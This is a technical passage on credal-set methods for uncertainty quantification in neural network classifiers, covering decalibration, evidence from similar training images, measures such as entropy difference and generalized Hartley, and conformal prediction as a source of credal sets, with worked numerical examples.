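With $\alpha$ at 0.6 or below, familiar images tended to get higher uncertainty scores than unfamiliar ones. The best results came with $\alpha = 1$, where in theory only the original prediction remains and every score is zero. Presumably the optimiser still allowed tiny shifts, either because the trained network was not quite the best fit or because of numerical tolerance. When the shifts are tiny, the width of a class's interval is roughly proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the network's original probability for that class, so the method does little more than rank images by the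 network's ordinary confidence.

A network that is confidently wrong will usually stay confident after decalibration. In the paper's example, BiomedCLIP, a model trained on figures and captions from medical articles, misclassified an image of a melanoma and had a small credal set.

The method's main advantage is that it needs only logits and some labelled data, so it works on models that nobody outside the developer can retrain. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* applied it to TabPFN, which was pretrained on about 130 million synthetic tables and classifies new rows using labelled examples in its input. Choosing the examples with the highest credal uncertainty produced more accurate predictions than choosing them at random. The experiment did not compare this with choosing by ordinary entropy, so it does not show that the credal set was necessary.

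The same paper tested a method that uses the network's internal features instead of its logits. It fits a normal distribution to the training features of each class and treats an image as unfamiliar if its features have low density. Its AUROC was 0.973 against SVHN and 0.969 against Places365, compared with 0.894 and 0.886 for decalibration, although it did worse on Fashion-MNIST. The features evidently contain information about familiarity that the output probabilities lack. But a density is not a credal set, and it is unclear how a density should affect a decision that depends on class probabilities.

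### Counting similar training images

CreWare, from *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, uses the features to build a credal set. It supplies what an ordinary network lacks, an equivalent of the number of training examples behind a particular prediction. Every training image $i$ gets a weight between 0 and 1 that depends on the distance between its features $z_i$ and those of the new image, $z$:

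$$w_i = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert z - z_i \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The evidence $e_k$ for class $k$ is the total weight of its training images. The local estimate of the class's probability is $\hat p_k = e_k / e$, where $e$ is the total evidence over all classes. In practice, the sums include only the 200 nearest images.

The method then treats the weights as if they were counts and applies the relative-likelihood condition to distributions over the classes at this one input. The likelihood of a distribution $p$ relative to the local estimate is $\prod_k (p_k/\hat p_k)^{e_k}$, and its logarithm is $-e$ times the KL divergence from $\hat p$ to $p$. Requiring the relative likelihood to be at least $\alpha$ therefore gives

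$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat p \,\|\, p) \;\leq\; \frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{e}.$$

All distributions within this radius are candidates. In practice, the method takes the smallest and largest probability of each class and uses the interval credal set. For $\alpha = 0.95$, the numerator is 0.051, and a class with a local estimate of 0.5 gets these intervals:

| Total evidence | Radius | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0005 | [0.484, 0.516] |
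| 10 | 0.005 | [0.449, 0.551] |
| 1 | 0.051 | [0.344, 0.656] |
| 0.1 | 0.51 | [0.10, 0.90] |
| 0.01 | 5.1 | [0.00001, 0.99999] |

The interval narrows as evidence accumulates, as in the imprecise Dirichlet model (IDM). Unlike in the IDM, its width also depends on the local estimate, so it can be narrow even when there is little evidence. If the evidence is equivalent to one training image of class A, the interval for A is [0.95, 1], whereas the IDM with $s = 1$ gives [0.5, 1].

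The amount of evidence an image has depends on the distance scale $\sigma$, which CreWare sets to 0.55 times the typical distance between a training image and its nearest neighbour. A training image at that typical distance from the new image has a weight of 0.19, and one at twice the distance has a weight of 0.0013. If 50 training images, half of them in class A, lie at the typical distance, the evidence is 9.6 and the interval for A is [0.45, 0.55]. If the same images are twice as far away, the evidence falls to 0.07 and the interval widens to [0.06, 0.94]. The local estimate is 0.5 in both cases, so CreWare, unlike decalibration, can distinguish a well-supported estimate of 0.5 from one with almost no support.

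The quality of CreWare's evidence depends on the network's features. If the network maps an unfamiliar image into the middle of a cluster of training images, CreWare treats those training images as similar to it and returns a small credal set. The paper lists this dependence on the features as a limitation.

### Interval weights, evidential networks and distillation

Another way to get intervals from one network is to give each weight a range. A weight in [0.4, 0.6] multiplied by an input of 2 gives a value in [0.8, 1.2], and later layers compute with these ranges until the network outputs bounds for each class. The ranges tend to widen from layer to layer because the calculation lets the same quantity take different values in different places, as happens when dividing bounds in a credal network.

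Evidential networks output a non-negative amount of evidence for each class. Adding one pseudo-count to each amount gives the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* uses the number of classes divided by the sum of these parameters as the uncertainty score. A credal version could consider every way of dividing the pseudo-counts among the classes, as the IDM does. With evidence of 3, 5 and 2 for three classes, the intervals would be [3/13, 6/13], [5/13, 8/13] and [2/13, 5/13]. Each interval's width, 3/13, equals the evidential score, so the credal version would rank images in the same order.

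The weak point of an evidential network is that it has to learn the evidence without labels that show how much is correct, whereas CreWare computes the evidence from training images. Wang and colleagues left evidential networks out of their comparison partly for this reason, and they cite work finding that these networks often fail to capture epistemic uncertainty.

Distillation trains one network, the student, to imitate an ensemble. In the running example, a credal student would learn to output the interval credal set of the three networks. It would need only as much computation per prediction as a single network, although someone must still train the ensemble first. The student also needs training inputs on which the ensemble disagrees. Accurate networks agree on most of the images they were trained on, so the student learns little from those images about how wide its intervals should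 be elsewhere.

### Labels that name several classes

An annotator who cannot tell whether a blurred animal is a cat or a dog could label it "cat or dog". A random-set network can use this label directly, whereas forcing the annotator to choose one class discards the ambiguity. The target belief for the label "A or B" is 1 for every set that contains both A and B, and 0 for all others. If annotators label 50 of 100 indistinguishable images A, 10 of them C and 40 "A or B", the beliefs that fit best are 0.5 for A, 0.1 for C and 0.9 for {A, B}. These beliefs give the same mass function as the example from Manchingal and colleagues.

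With imprecise labels, the loss does reward mass on larger sets, and this mass represents the share of images that annotators could not resolve. Like the counterfactual bounds from a randomised trial, the credal set would narrow only with a different kind of information, such as sharper photographs or more expert annotators, and not with more images of the same kind.

### Language models

Models that match images to text can classify images without training on the task. The user writes a short description for each class, such as "This is a photo of a dog", and the model's similarity scores serve as logits. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* used such models to compare credal sets across languages, with CIFAR-10 training images as the labelled data. CLIP, a widely used model of this kind, classified 89% of the test images correctly with English descriptions, 34% with Chinese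 and 9% with Swahili. For a photograph of a bird, CLIP's credal set was small in English and wide across all classes in Chinese and Swahili. SigLIP, a later model, was 91% accurate in Chinese and as confident about the bird there as in English. For this image, the sets were widest where the models were least accurate. Swahili uses the same word for "bird" and "airplane", so some of the uncertainty came from the descriptions. The paper notes that its credal sets do not yet account for the choice of labels and prompts.

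Woodley and colleagues mention that random-set networks now extend to language models, which predict the next token (a word or part of a word) instead of a class. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has $2^{32{,}000}$ subsets, so the choice of sets matters even more than with images. The size of the credal set is also harder to interpret. A mass of 0.4 on {"film", "movie"} makes the set as large as a mass of 0.4 on {"guilty", "innocent"}, but only the second reflects uncertainty about the answer. Warning a reader about a doubtful claim requires a measure of uncertainty about what the whole answer means, which a credal set over the next token does not provide.

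## Measuring how uncertain a credal set is

A program that abstains on its most uncertain inputs has to rank inputs by uncertainty. If one credal set contains another, the larger one is at least as uncertain, but most pairs are not nested. Suppose that, in a two-class problem, the probability of class A lies in [0.40, 0.60] for one image and in [0.01, 0.21] for another. Neither interval contains the other, so the program needs a numerical score for each. *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier, Destercke and Shaker, 2022) points out that many scores are consistent with set inclusion, and that researchers usually choose among them by listing properties a good measure should have.

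### Properties of a good measure

*Is the Volume of a Credal Set a Good Measure* (Sale, Caprio and Hüllermeier, 2023) uses seven such properties, or axioms. *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* (González-García, Chau and colleagues, 2026) keeps four of them and adds one that makes computation easier.

| Property | Requirement | In which list |
|---|---|---|
| Boundedness | The score has a smallest and a largest possible value | Both |
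| Continuity | A tiny change in the credal set changes the score only slightly | Both |
| Monotonicity | Enlarging the set never lowers the score | Both |
| Probability consistency | For a set with one member, a measure of epistemic uncertainty is zero, and a measure of total uncertainty depends only on that member | Both |
| Subadditivity | The score for two variables together is at most the sum of their separate scores | 2023 |
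| Additivity | The two sides are equal if the variables are independent | 2023 |
| Invariance | Moving or rotating the set does not change the score | 2023 |
| Extreme points | Checking the corners of the set is enough to find the score | 2026 |

González-García and colleagues leave out subadditivity and additivity because a classifier usually predicts one variable at a time. Invariance is also debatable. The intervals [0.40, 0.60] and [0.01, 0.21] are equally wide, so an invariant measure gives them the same score. But only the first leaves open which class is more probable, so someone who has to name a class would gain more from narrowing it. Hüllermeier and colleagues conclude that the axioms should depend on the purpose of the measure.

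### Measures for second-order distributions

The usual measures for Bayesian networks and deep ensembles start from Shannon entropy,

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k,$$

which is 0 when one class is certain and reaches its maximum of $\log_2 K$ bits when all $K$ classes are equally probable. For $M$ equally weighted predictions $p_1, \dots, p_M$ with average $\bar p$, the standard split is

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} H(p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

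Shaker and Hüllermeier (2021) explain in *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Quantification* that fixing one network removes the epistemic uncertainty, so the entropy of its prediction is purely aleatoric. Nobody knows which network is right, so the formula averages this entropy over all of them. The remainder $I$ is the mutual information between the outcome and the choice of network, and it is large when the networks make very different predictions.

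The predictions of the three networks in the running example have entropies of 1.157, 1.361 and 1.578 bits, with an average of 1.365. Their average prediction, (0.527, 0.307, 0.167), has an entropy of 1.441 bits, so the mutual information is 0.076 bits. Mutual information is the epistemic score that the credal wrapper and credal deep ensembles outperform in earlier sections.

*Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) proposes measuring each class separately. In the version based on variance, the epistemic uncertainty of a class is the variance of its probability across the networks. Adding these up over the classes gives

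$$\sum_k \Big[\bar p_k(1-\bar p_k) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_m p_{m,k}(1-p_{m,k})\Big].$$

In the example, the variances are 0.017 for A, 0.007 for B and 0.009 for C, for a total of 0.033, so the networks disagree most about A. The label-wise variance is the expected reduction in squared error from learning which network is right, whereas mutual information is the expected reduction in log loss.

A third measure uses the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into another. Here it turns the networks' list of predictions into a single prediction $p^*$, chosen to make the move as short as possible:

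$$\min_{p^*} \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \tfrac12 \sum_k |p_{m,k} - p^*_k|.$$

Network 2's output is a best choice of $p^*$. Its distance is 0.2 from each of the other two outputs and 0 from itself, so the score is 0.4/3 = 0.133. Wang and colleagues leave out the division by $M$ in their comparison of sets and distributions. This does not change the ranking of inputs as long as the ensemble size is fixed.

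### The dispute over mutual information

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, accept the mathematics of the entropy split but question its interpretation. They compare a flat distribution over a coin's bias with one that puts half the probability on a two-headed coin and half on a two-tailed one. Both distributions give heads a probability of 1/2, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit in each case. The mutual information is 0.28 bits for the flat distribution and 1 bit for the other. Wimmer and colleagues think the flat distribution should have the higher value, because it is meant to represent complete ignorance, while a forecaster who has narrowed the coin down to two possibilities already knows a lot.

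A Bayesian can reply that mutual information measures how much we expect the next toss to reveal about the coin. One toss settles whether a coin is two-headed or two-tailed, but reveals little about a bias that could be anywhere between 0 and 1. Wimmer and colleagues note that the entropy split was originally proposed for active learning, where a program chooses which examples to have labelled, and mutual information suits that purpose well. Their objection also assumes that a flat distribution describes ignorance well, which the cube example in the first section gives reason to doubt.

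Their criticism of the aleatoric part is harder to answer. For the flat distribution, the average entropy is 0.72 bits. The true aleatoric uncertainty is 1 bit if the coin is fair and 0 if it is two-headed, so this estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound. Tossing a fair coin many times would also raise the estimate from 0.72 towards 1, even though aleatoric uncertainty is supposed to be the part that more data cannot change.

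### Three measures for credal sets

The most common measure of epistemic uncertainty for a credal set, also used by the credal wrapper, is the largest entropy in the set (upper entropy) minus the smallest (lower entropy). For the interval set of the running example, the distribution with the largest entropy is the most even one that the bounds allow. A's probability must be at least 0.38. Splitting the remaining 0.62 equally would give B and C 0.31 each, but C's upper bound is 0.30, so the most even distribution is (0.38, 0.32, 0.30). This is network 3's output, with an entropy of 1.578 bits. The smallest entropy always occurs at a corner of the set, in this case network 1's output, with 1.157 bits. The difference is 0.421 bits.

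The generalized Hartley measure comes from set theory. If all someone knows is that the answer is one of $n$ options, the Hartley measure of their uncertainty is $\log_2 n$. For a credal set, the generalized version averages this over sets of classes, weighting each set by its mass:

$$GH = \sum_S m(S) \log_2 |S|.$$

The masses come from the formula that random-set networks use, with lower probabilities in place of beliefs. The mass of "A or B" is 0.70 − 0.38 − 0.20 = 0.12.

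| Set of classes | Lower probability | Mass | $\log_2$ of size | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| A or B | 0.70 | 0.12 | 1 | 0.12 |
| A or C | 0.60 | 0.12 | 1 | 0.12 |
| B or C | 0.30 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A, B or C | 1 | 0.08 | 1.585 | 0.127 |

The total is 0.367 bits. The masses always sum to 1, but some can be negative. For example, if each of three classes has a probability between 0 and 0.5, every pair has a mass of 0.5 and the set of all three has a mass of −0.5. The measure is still positive, at 0.71 bits, but the masses no longer describe a division of probability among sets.

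Maximum mean imprecision is the largest gap between the upper and lower probability of any event. Using the total variation distance, as Wang and colleagues do, the formula is

$$\max_S\,[\overline P(S) - \underline P(S)].$$

The gap is 0.70 − 0.38 = 0.32 for A and 0.20 for both B and C. An event and its opposite always have the same gap, so the pairs have these gaps too. The answer is therefore 0.32, the largest gap for any event.

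### Equal widths and unequal scores

The measures use different scales, so an entropy difference of 0.421 does not indicate more uncertainty than a mutual information of 0.076. It makes more sense to compare each measure's values across inputs. The last two columns give these values for the two images from the start of this section, assuming an ensemble of two networks whose outputs are the ends of each interval.

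| Measure | Running example | A in [0.40, 0.60] | A in [0.01, 0.21] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.076 | 0.029 | 0.089 |
| Label-wise variance | 0.033 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Wasserstein measure | 0.133 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Entropy difference | 0.421 | 0.029 | 0.661 |
| Generalized Hartley | 0.367 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Maximum mean imprecision | 0.320 | 0.200 | 0.200 |

The difference between maximum and minimum entropy is 23 times as large for the interval [0.01, 0.21] as for [0.40, 0.60], although both have length 0.20. Entropy changes steeply near 0 and hardly at all near 1/2, so the difference can be close to zero even when two networks disagree about which class is more probable. With two classes, the Hartley measure and maximum mean imprecision both equal the length of the interval, wherever it lies.

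The entropy difference can also be the same for sets of very different sizes and shapes. With two classes, the probability intervals [0, 0.5] and [0, 1] both have an entropy difference of 1 bit, because each includes a distribution that makes one class certain and another that makes both classes equally likely. With three classes, the line segment from certainty in A to the uniform distribution and the triangle of all possible distributions both have an entropy difference of 1.585 bits. The Hartley measure is 0.667 for the segment and 1.585 for the triangle. Hüllermeier and colleagues explain that the entropy difference measures the range of possible entropies, which is uncertainty about how random the outcome is. The Hartley measure reflects uncertainty about the distribution itself.

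Removing network 2 from the running example does not change the entropy difference or maximum mean imprecision, because networks 1 and 3 alone determine both. The Hartley measure falls from 0.367 to 0.32, because it combines the lower probabilities of all the events. It did best of the three credal measures in tests by Wang and colleagues, who suggest this may be because it uses more of the credal set's structure.

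However, all three scores are the same for the hull credal set and the interval credal set in this example. A program that used any of them to decide when to abstain would treat the two sets alike, even though maximality selects A alone under the hull but not under the interval set.

### The cost of computing them

Computing the Hartley measure requires the mass of every set of classes. With $K$ classes there are $2^K$ sets, and computing each mass means adding and subtracting the lower probabilities of all its subsets, which takes $3^K$ terms in total. That is 59,049 terms for 10 classes and about 3.5 billion for 20. Merging unlikely classes reduces the number, but then the score depends on how the user merges them.

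González-García and colleagues prove that, for a hull credal set, maximum mean imprecision equals the largest total variation distance between two members, so it can be computed without checking every event. The total variation distance between $p$ and $q$ is $\frac12\sum_k |p_k - q_k|$, and the largest one always occurs between two corners. An ensemble of five networks therefore needs only ten comparisons, even with 1,000 classes. In the running example, the distances are 0.20 between networks 1 and 2, 0.20 between networks 2 and 3, and 0.32 between networks 1 and 3.

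Computing the entropy difference requires optimising to find each input's upper entropy. González-García and colleagues timed the measures on 59 tabular datasets with at most ten classes. Scoring a whole test set took an average of 9.3 seconds with the entropy difference, 8.7 with the Hartley measure and 0.004 with the pairwise distances.

### Why volume fails beyond two classes

The most obvious way to measure a credal set is by its size. With two classes, the size is the length of an interval, and Sale and colleagues show that this satisfies most of their axioms. With three classes, the natural equivalent is area, which can be zero even when the networks disagree. Without network 2, the hull in the running example is a line segment with zero area, although networks 1 and 3 still differ by 0.32 on the probability of A. With $K$ classes, the hull of fewer than $K$ predictions is flat in at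 least one direction. An ordinary ensemble of five networks on a ten-class problem therefore has a hull with zero volume.

Measuring flat sets by their length instead makes the measure discontinuous. Sale and colleagues show this with a series of ever thinner triangles, whose areas approach zero even though their limit is a segment with a positive length. The measure also isn't monotonic. The hull of all three networks has an area of 0.035, while its side from network 1 to network 3 has a length of 0.40, so the side would count as more uncertain than the triangle that contains it.

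Volume also becomes unstable as the number of classes grows. Sale and colleagues prove that most of a credal set's volume then lies close to its boundary, so a slight change to the boundary can greatly change the volume. For example, shrinking a set by 5% in every direction leaves 90% of its volume with three classes, 63% with ten and 0.6% with 100. Maximum mean imprecision would fall by 5% in each case.

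### Splitting uncertainty by subtraction

Many researchers want separate numbers for aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty that add up to the total. According to Shaker and Hüllermeier, the Hartley measure is well justified for the epistemic part, but nobody has found an equally well-justified extension of Shannon entropy for the aleatoric part. Researchers therefore take upper entropy as the total, choose a measure for one part and obtain the other by subtraction. The running example can be split in two ways:

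$$1.578 = \underbrace{1.157}_{\text{lower entropy}} + \underbrace{0.421}_{\text{remainder}}, \qquad 1.578 = \underbrace{1.211}_{\text{remainder}} + \underbrace{0.367}_{\text{Hartley}}.$$

With the Bayesian estimate of 1.365 bits, the same three outputs now have three different amounts of aleatoric uncertainty.

Hüllermeier and colleagues question whether any such split makes sense. Under complete ignorance, total and epistemic uncertainty should both be at their maximum, which leaves nothing for the aleatoric part. Both methods therefore give the untossed coin from the first section an aleatoric uncertainty of zero, which would be right for a coin known to be two-headed. But a forecaster who knows nothing about the coin doesn't know how random it is either. Hüllermeier and colleagues also doubt that the parts are similar enough to add, since the Hartley measure describes a lack of knowledge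 about a distribution, while entropy describes randomness in outcomes.

The lower entropy also falls as the credal set grows. It is 1.578 bits for network 3's output alone, 1.361 after adding network 2, and 1.157 after adding network 1 as well. The image has not changed, so it would be odd to conclude that its class has become less random.

George Klir, who helped develop these measures, argued that only the total needs to satisfy the axioms, as long as the two parts complement each other. Upper entropy satisfies the usual axioms, but it reaches its maximum whenever the credal set contains the uniform distribution. A coin known to be fair and a coin about which nothing is known therefore both have a total uncertainty of 1 bit.

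Hüllermeier and colleagues prefer to treat lower entropy as a lower bound on aleatoric uncertainty. A lower bound should fall as more distributions become possible, so the behaviour that looked odd is correct under this reading. In the running example, aleatoric uncertainty would be an interval from 1.157 to 1.578 bits, with epistemic uncertainty reported separately. The disputed scores may still rank inputs usefully, but 1.157 bits should not be taken as the actual randomness of the outcome.

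### Distance from certainty

González-García and colleagues develop this idea into a system in which each kind of uncertainty has its own definition and nothing comes from subtraction. Their starting point is certainty, meaning a distribution that gives one class probability 1. With the total variation distance, the distance from $p$ to certainty in class $k$ is $1 - p_k$. The three definitions are then

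$$TU = 1 - \max_k \underline P(k), \qquad AU = \{\,1 - \max_k p_k : p \in K\,\}, \qquad EU = \tfrac12 \max_{p,q \in K} d(p,q),$$

where $K$ is the credal set and $d$ is the total variation distance.

Total uncertainty is the largest distance from any member of the credal set to certainty in one class, minimized over classes. In the running example, the minimizing class is A and the total is 1 − 0.38 = 0.62. This is also the highest error rate that the credal set allows for the class that Gamma-maximin picks.

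Aleatoric uncertainty is a set of values, one for each candidate distribution. Each value is the error rate of predicting the most probable class when that distribution is the true one. The networks' values are 0.30, 0.50 and 0.62, and the full set is the interval [0.30, 0.62] for both the hull and the interval credal set. Epistemic uncertainty is half the distance of 0.32, which is 0.16. The halving ensures that epistemic uncertainty never exceeds total uncertainty.

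These definitions distinguish the two coins in the way that entropy does not:

| | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin known to be fair | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Coin about which nothing is known | 1 | [0, 0.5] | 0.5 |

With two classes, the total equals the lowest aleatoric value plus twice the epistemic value, which recovers a measure that Hüllermeier and colleagues had proposed for that case. This equality also holds in the running example, but not in general. If one network outputs (0.5, 0.5, 0) and another outputs (0.5, 0, 0.5), the total is 0.5, but the lowest aleatoric value plus twice the epistemic value is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

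Total and epistemic uncertainty satisfy all five axioms in the 2026 list. Aleatoric uncertainty can reach its maximum away from the corners of the credal set, so finding the upper end of its interval may take a linear program. For example, if two networks predict (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), each prediction has an aleatoric value of 0.40, but their average, (0.35, 0.30, 0.35), is also in the hull and has a value of 0.65.

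Intervals alone do not determine how to rank inputs by uncertainty. For selective prediction, González-García and colleagues rank by the lower end and use the upper end only to break ties. An image with an interval of [0.31, 0.31] would therefore count as more uncertain than the running example, whose interval is [0.30, 0.62]. Exact ties between neural network outputs are rare, so the upper end almost never affects the ranking.

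The epistemic part is also less new than the rest of the proposal. With the total variation distance, the proposed measure is always half of maximum mean imprecision. González-García and colleagues object to maximum mean imprecision because different credal sets can have the same lower and upper probabilities, and this objection applies equally to their measure. The framework also allows other distances. For example, a Wasserstein distance between classes could make a disagreement between "car" and "truck" count for less than one between "car" and "cat".

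A single bad network can distort measures that depend on the corners of a credal set. González-García and colleagues tested this by adding a model that always predicts the same class with probability 1. On Fashion-MNIST and SVHN, accuracy then fell as they rejected the inputs with the highest uncertainty scores. Suppose the added model always predicts C. In the running example, the lower probabilities of A and B drop to 0, C's stays at 0.10, and the total uncertainty becomes 0.90. For a clear image on which the other three networks all output (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), the total uncertainty becomes 0.99, so the program would reject the clear image first. González-García and colleagues attribute the problem to the faulty credal set but acknowledge that their measures may be more sensitive to it than other measures are. The entropy of the four networks' average prediction would still rank the two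 images correctly, at 0.88 bits for the clear image and 1.55 for the running example.

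## Conformal prediction and credal sets

None of the neural-network methods described so far guarantees that its credal set contains the true distribution, and measuring the set's size better does not correct a set that misses it. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and Glenn Shafer set out in a 2005 book, predicts a set of labels and offers a guarantee about how often that set contains the correct label. This guarantee does not depend on the quality of the model. Researchers have since turned the method's output into credal sets and used the method to calibrate credal sets produced in other ways.

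### Split conformal prediction

The most common version works in five steps:

1. Train a classifier on one part of the data and keep $n$ other labelled examples for calibration.
2. Choose a nonconformity score $s(x, y)$, which is high when label $y$ fits input $x$ badly. A common choice is one minus the classifier's probability for $y$.
3. Compute the score of the correct label for each calibration example.
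4. For a new input, compute the score of every possible label and convert it into a p-value:
$$\pi(y) = \frac{1 + \text{number of calibration scores that are at least } s(x, y)}{n + 1}.$$
5. Predict all the labels whose p-value exceeds the chosen error level $\alpha$.

Suppose the classifier averages the three networks in the running example and there are 99 calibration images. Its probabilities of 0.527, 0.307 and 0.167 for A, B and C give scores of 0.473, 0.693 and 0.833. If 69 calibration scores are at least 0.473, 39 are at least 0.693 and 4 are at least 0.833, the p-values are 0.70, 0.40 and 0.05. With an error level of 0.1, the predicted set is {A, B}. The p-values add up to 1.15, so they are not class probabilities.

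The guarantee requires the calibration examples and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this, but images from a new scanner would not. Under exchangeability, the score of the new image's correct label is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores. The label's p-value is 0.10 or less only if its score is one of the ten largest, which happens 10% of the time. The predicted set therefore contains the correct label with probability 0.9, or more if there are ties. This holds for a bad classifier too, although its sets will be larger.

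The 90% is an average over inputs. A method that covers the correct label for 95% of easy images and 70% of hard ones meets the guarantee if four images in five are easy. *Beyond Prediction-Set Size* (Chau, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2026) points out that the guarantee also averages over calibration samples, so an unlucky sample can give lower coverage. Conditional coverage, which means covering the correct label with probability 0.9 for every input, would be much more useful to a patient with an unusual condition. Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman showed in 2013 that a finite sample cannot support this guarantee without further assumptions.

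### From p-values to a credal set

Leonardo Cella and Ryan Martin showed in 2021 and 2022 how to treat conformal p-values as upper probabilities. The upper probability of an event is the largest p-value of any label in it, and the lower probability follows from the labels outside it:

$$\overline{P}(S) = \max_{y \in S} \pi(y), \qquad \underline{P}(S) = 1 - \max_{y \notin S} \pi(y).$$

The induced credal set contains every distribution that respects all these bounds. Suppose for now that A has a p-value of 1 instead of 0.70, while B and C keep theirs:

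| Event | Lower probability | Upper probability |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0.40 |
| C | 0 | 0.05 |
| A or B | 0.95 | 1 |
| A or C | 0.60 | 1 |
| B or C | 0 | 0.40 |

At an error level of 0.1, the conformal set is still A and B, with a lower probability of 0.95. It is also the smallest set whose lower probability reaches 0.9, since A alone has only 0.60. An imprecise highest density region is the smallest set of labels that has sufficient probability under every distribution in a credal set. Caprio, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025) proved in *Conformal Prediction Regions Are Imprecise Highest Density Regions* that this region and the conformal set coincide at every error level. Their definition requires a lower probability of exactly $1 - \alpha$, which is usually impossible with p-values from a finite sample. Chau and colleagues proved the result for split conformal prediction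 with a lower probability of at least $1 - \alpha$, and this version covers the example.

If a set leaves out a label with a p-value above $\alpha$, the upper probability that the true label is outside the set is also above $\alpha$, so the set's lower probability is below $1 - \alpha$. Any set whose lower probability is at least $1 - \alpha$ must therefore include every label in the conformal set, and the conformal set itself meets this threshold.

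Conversely, the conformal sets at all error levels together determine the induced credal set, so translating from one to the other adds no information. The translation does extend the guarantee to events. If a doctor dismisses every event with an upper probability of 0.05 or less, the correct label will be in a dismissed event at most 5% of the time, on average over inputs. But the doctor could get the same protection by dismissing every label with a p-value of 0.05 or less.

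### When no label has a p-value of 1

The construction requires at least one label to have a p-value of 1, a condition that Cella and Martin call consonance. With the original p-values of 0.70, 0.40 and 0.05, the upper probability of "A, B or C" would be 0.70. Every distribution gives that event probability 1, so no distribution would satisfy the bounds and the credal set would be empty. Consonance usually holds when the target is continuous, because some value fits the data best, but it often fails when there are only a few classes.

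Cella and Martin proposed two repairs. One divides all the p-values by the largest, which gives 1, 0.57 and 0.07. The other raises the largest to 1 and leaves the others unchanged, which gives 1, 0.40 and 0.05. Chau and colleagues use the second repair, which gives a smaller credal set. This repair can only enlarge the conformal sets, so they still cover the label at least as often as required.

However, raising the largest p-value to 1 can hide a warning. Suppose an accurate classifier gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31 for an odd image. Few calibration images have scores this high, so the p-values might be 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. At an error level of 0.1 the conformal set is empty, so the user can see that no label fits. Raising A's p-value to 1 gives A a lower probability of 0.98, although the classifier can hardly choose between the three labels. Dividing all three p-values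 by the largest would instead give 1, 0.67 and 0.33, and a much larger credal set. The choice of repair matters most for images like this one, where a warning would be useful. Chau and colleagues acknowledge that the warning is lost and suggest reporting the original largest p-value separately.

### Why the induced set does not measure ignorance

Chau and colleagues interpret the size of the induced credal set as total uncertainty, which mixes the randomness of the label with errors in the model and the limits of the calibration data. The two coins from the first section show why the size does not measure epistemic uncertainty alone. Let an outcome's nonconformity score be one minus its observed frequency. For the coin with 500 heads and 500 tails, all the tosses have the same score, so heads and tails both get a p-value of 1. The untossed coin has no other scores to compare with, so both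 p-values are again 1. The induced credal set is therefore [0, 1] for both coins.

The set may also leave out the true distribution. Caprio and colleagues give an example with 20 As, 30 Bs and 50 Cs, where the labels A, B and C have p-values of 21/101, 51/101 and 1. They infer from work by Martin that the induced set contains the true distribution, but this cannot be right for every sample. Suppose the true probabilities are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. In 46% of samples of 100, A and B together come up at most 49 times. The upper probability of "A or B" is then at most 50/101, which is below the true probability of 0.5, so the induced set misses the true distribution in at least 46% of samples. This is consistent with the conformal guarantee, which concerns the next label and averages over samples.

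Caprio and colleagues themselves note another problem. Consonance pushes the set towards a corner of the triangle of distributions. Whenever a label has a p-value of 1, the set contains the distribution that assigns that label probability 1. The lowest entropy in the set is then zero, so if it is used to measure aleatoric uncertainty, the result is zero for every input, including the well-tested coin.

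### Calibrating the distance between distributions

Conformal prediction can be applied to distributions instead of labels to get a credal set with a guarantee about distributions. This needs first-order data, where each input has a distribution over labels, for example from many annotators. In *Conformalized Credal Set Predictors*, Javanmardi, Stutz and Hüllermeier (2024) train a network to predict these distributions on one part of the data. They then measure the distance between each predicted distribution and the true one on the rest. The credal set for a new input contains all distributions within a threshold distance of the prediction. With 500 calibration examples and an error level of 0.2, the threshold is the 401st smallest distance.

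For network 2's prediction, (0.50, 0.40, 0.10), and a threshold of 0.2 in total variation distance, the credal set has probabilities between 0.30 and 0.70 for A, 0.20 and 0.60 for B, and 0 and 0.30 for C. The credal set contains the true distribution with probability at least $1 - \alpha$, again on average over inputs. This guarantee requires exchangeability but no assumption about the network.

With a fixed distance, two inputs with the same prediction always get the same credal set, as with decalibration. A second version therefore trains the network to output a Dirichlet distribution and uses one minus the relative likelihood of the true distribution under that Dirichlet as the score. A more spread-out Dirichlet gives a larger set, so the set's size can vary with the input.

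Javanmardi and colleagues tested five scores on ChaosNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people as entailment, neutral or contradiction. They used 2,113 pairs for training, 500 for calibration and 500 for testing, and repeated the split ten times. For all five scores, the credal sets contained the distribution of the annotators' labels at least as often, on average, as the target rate.

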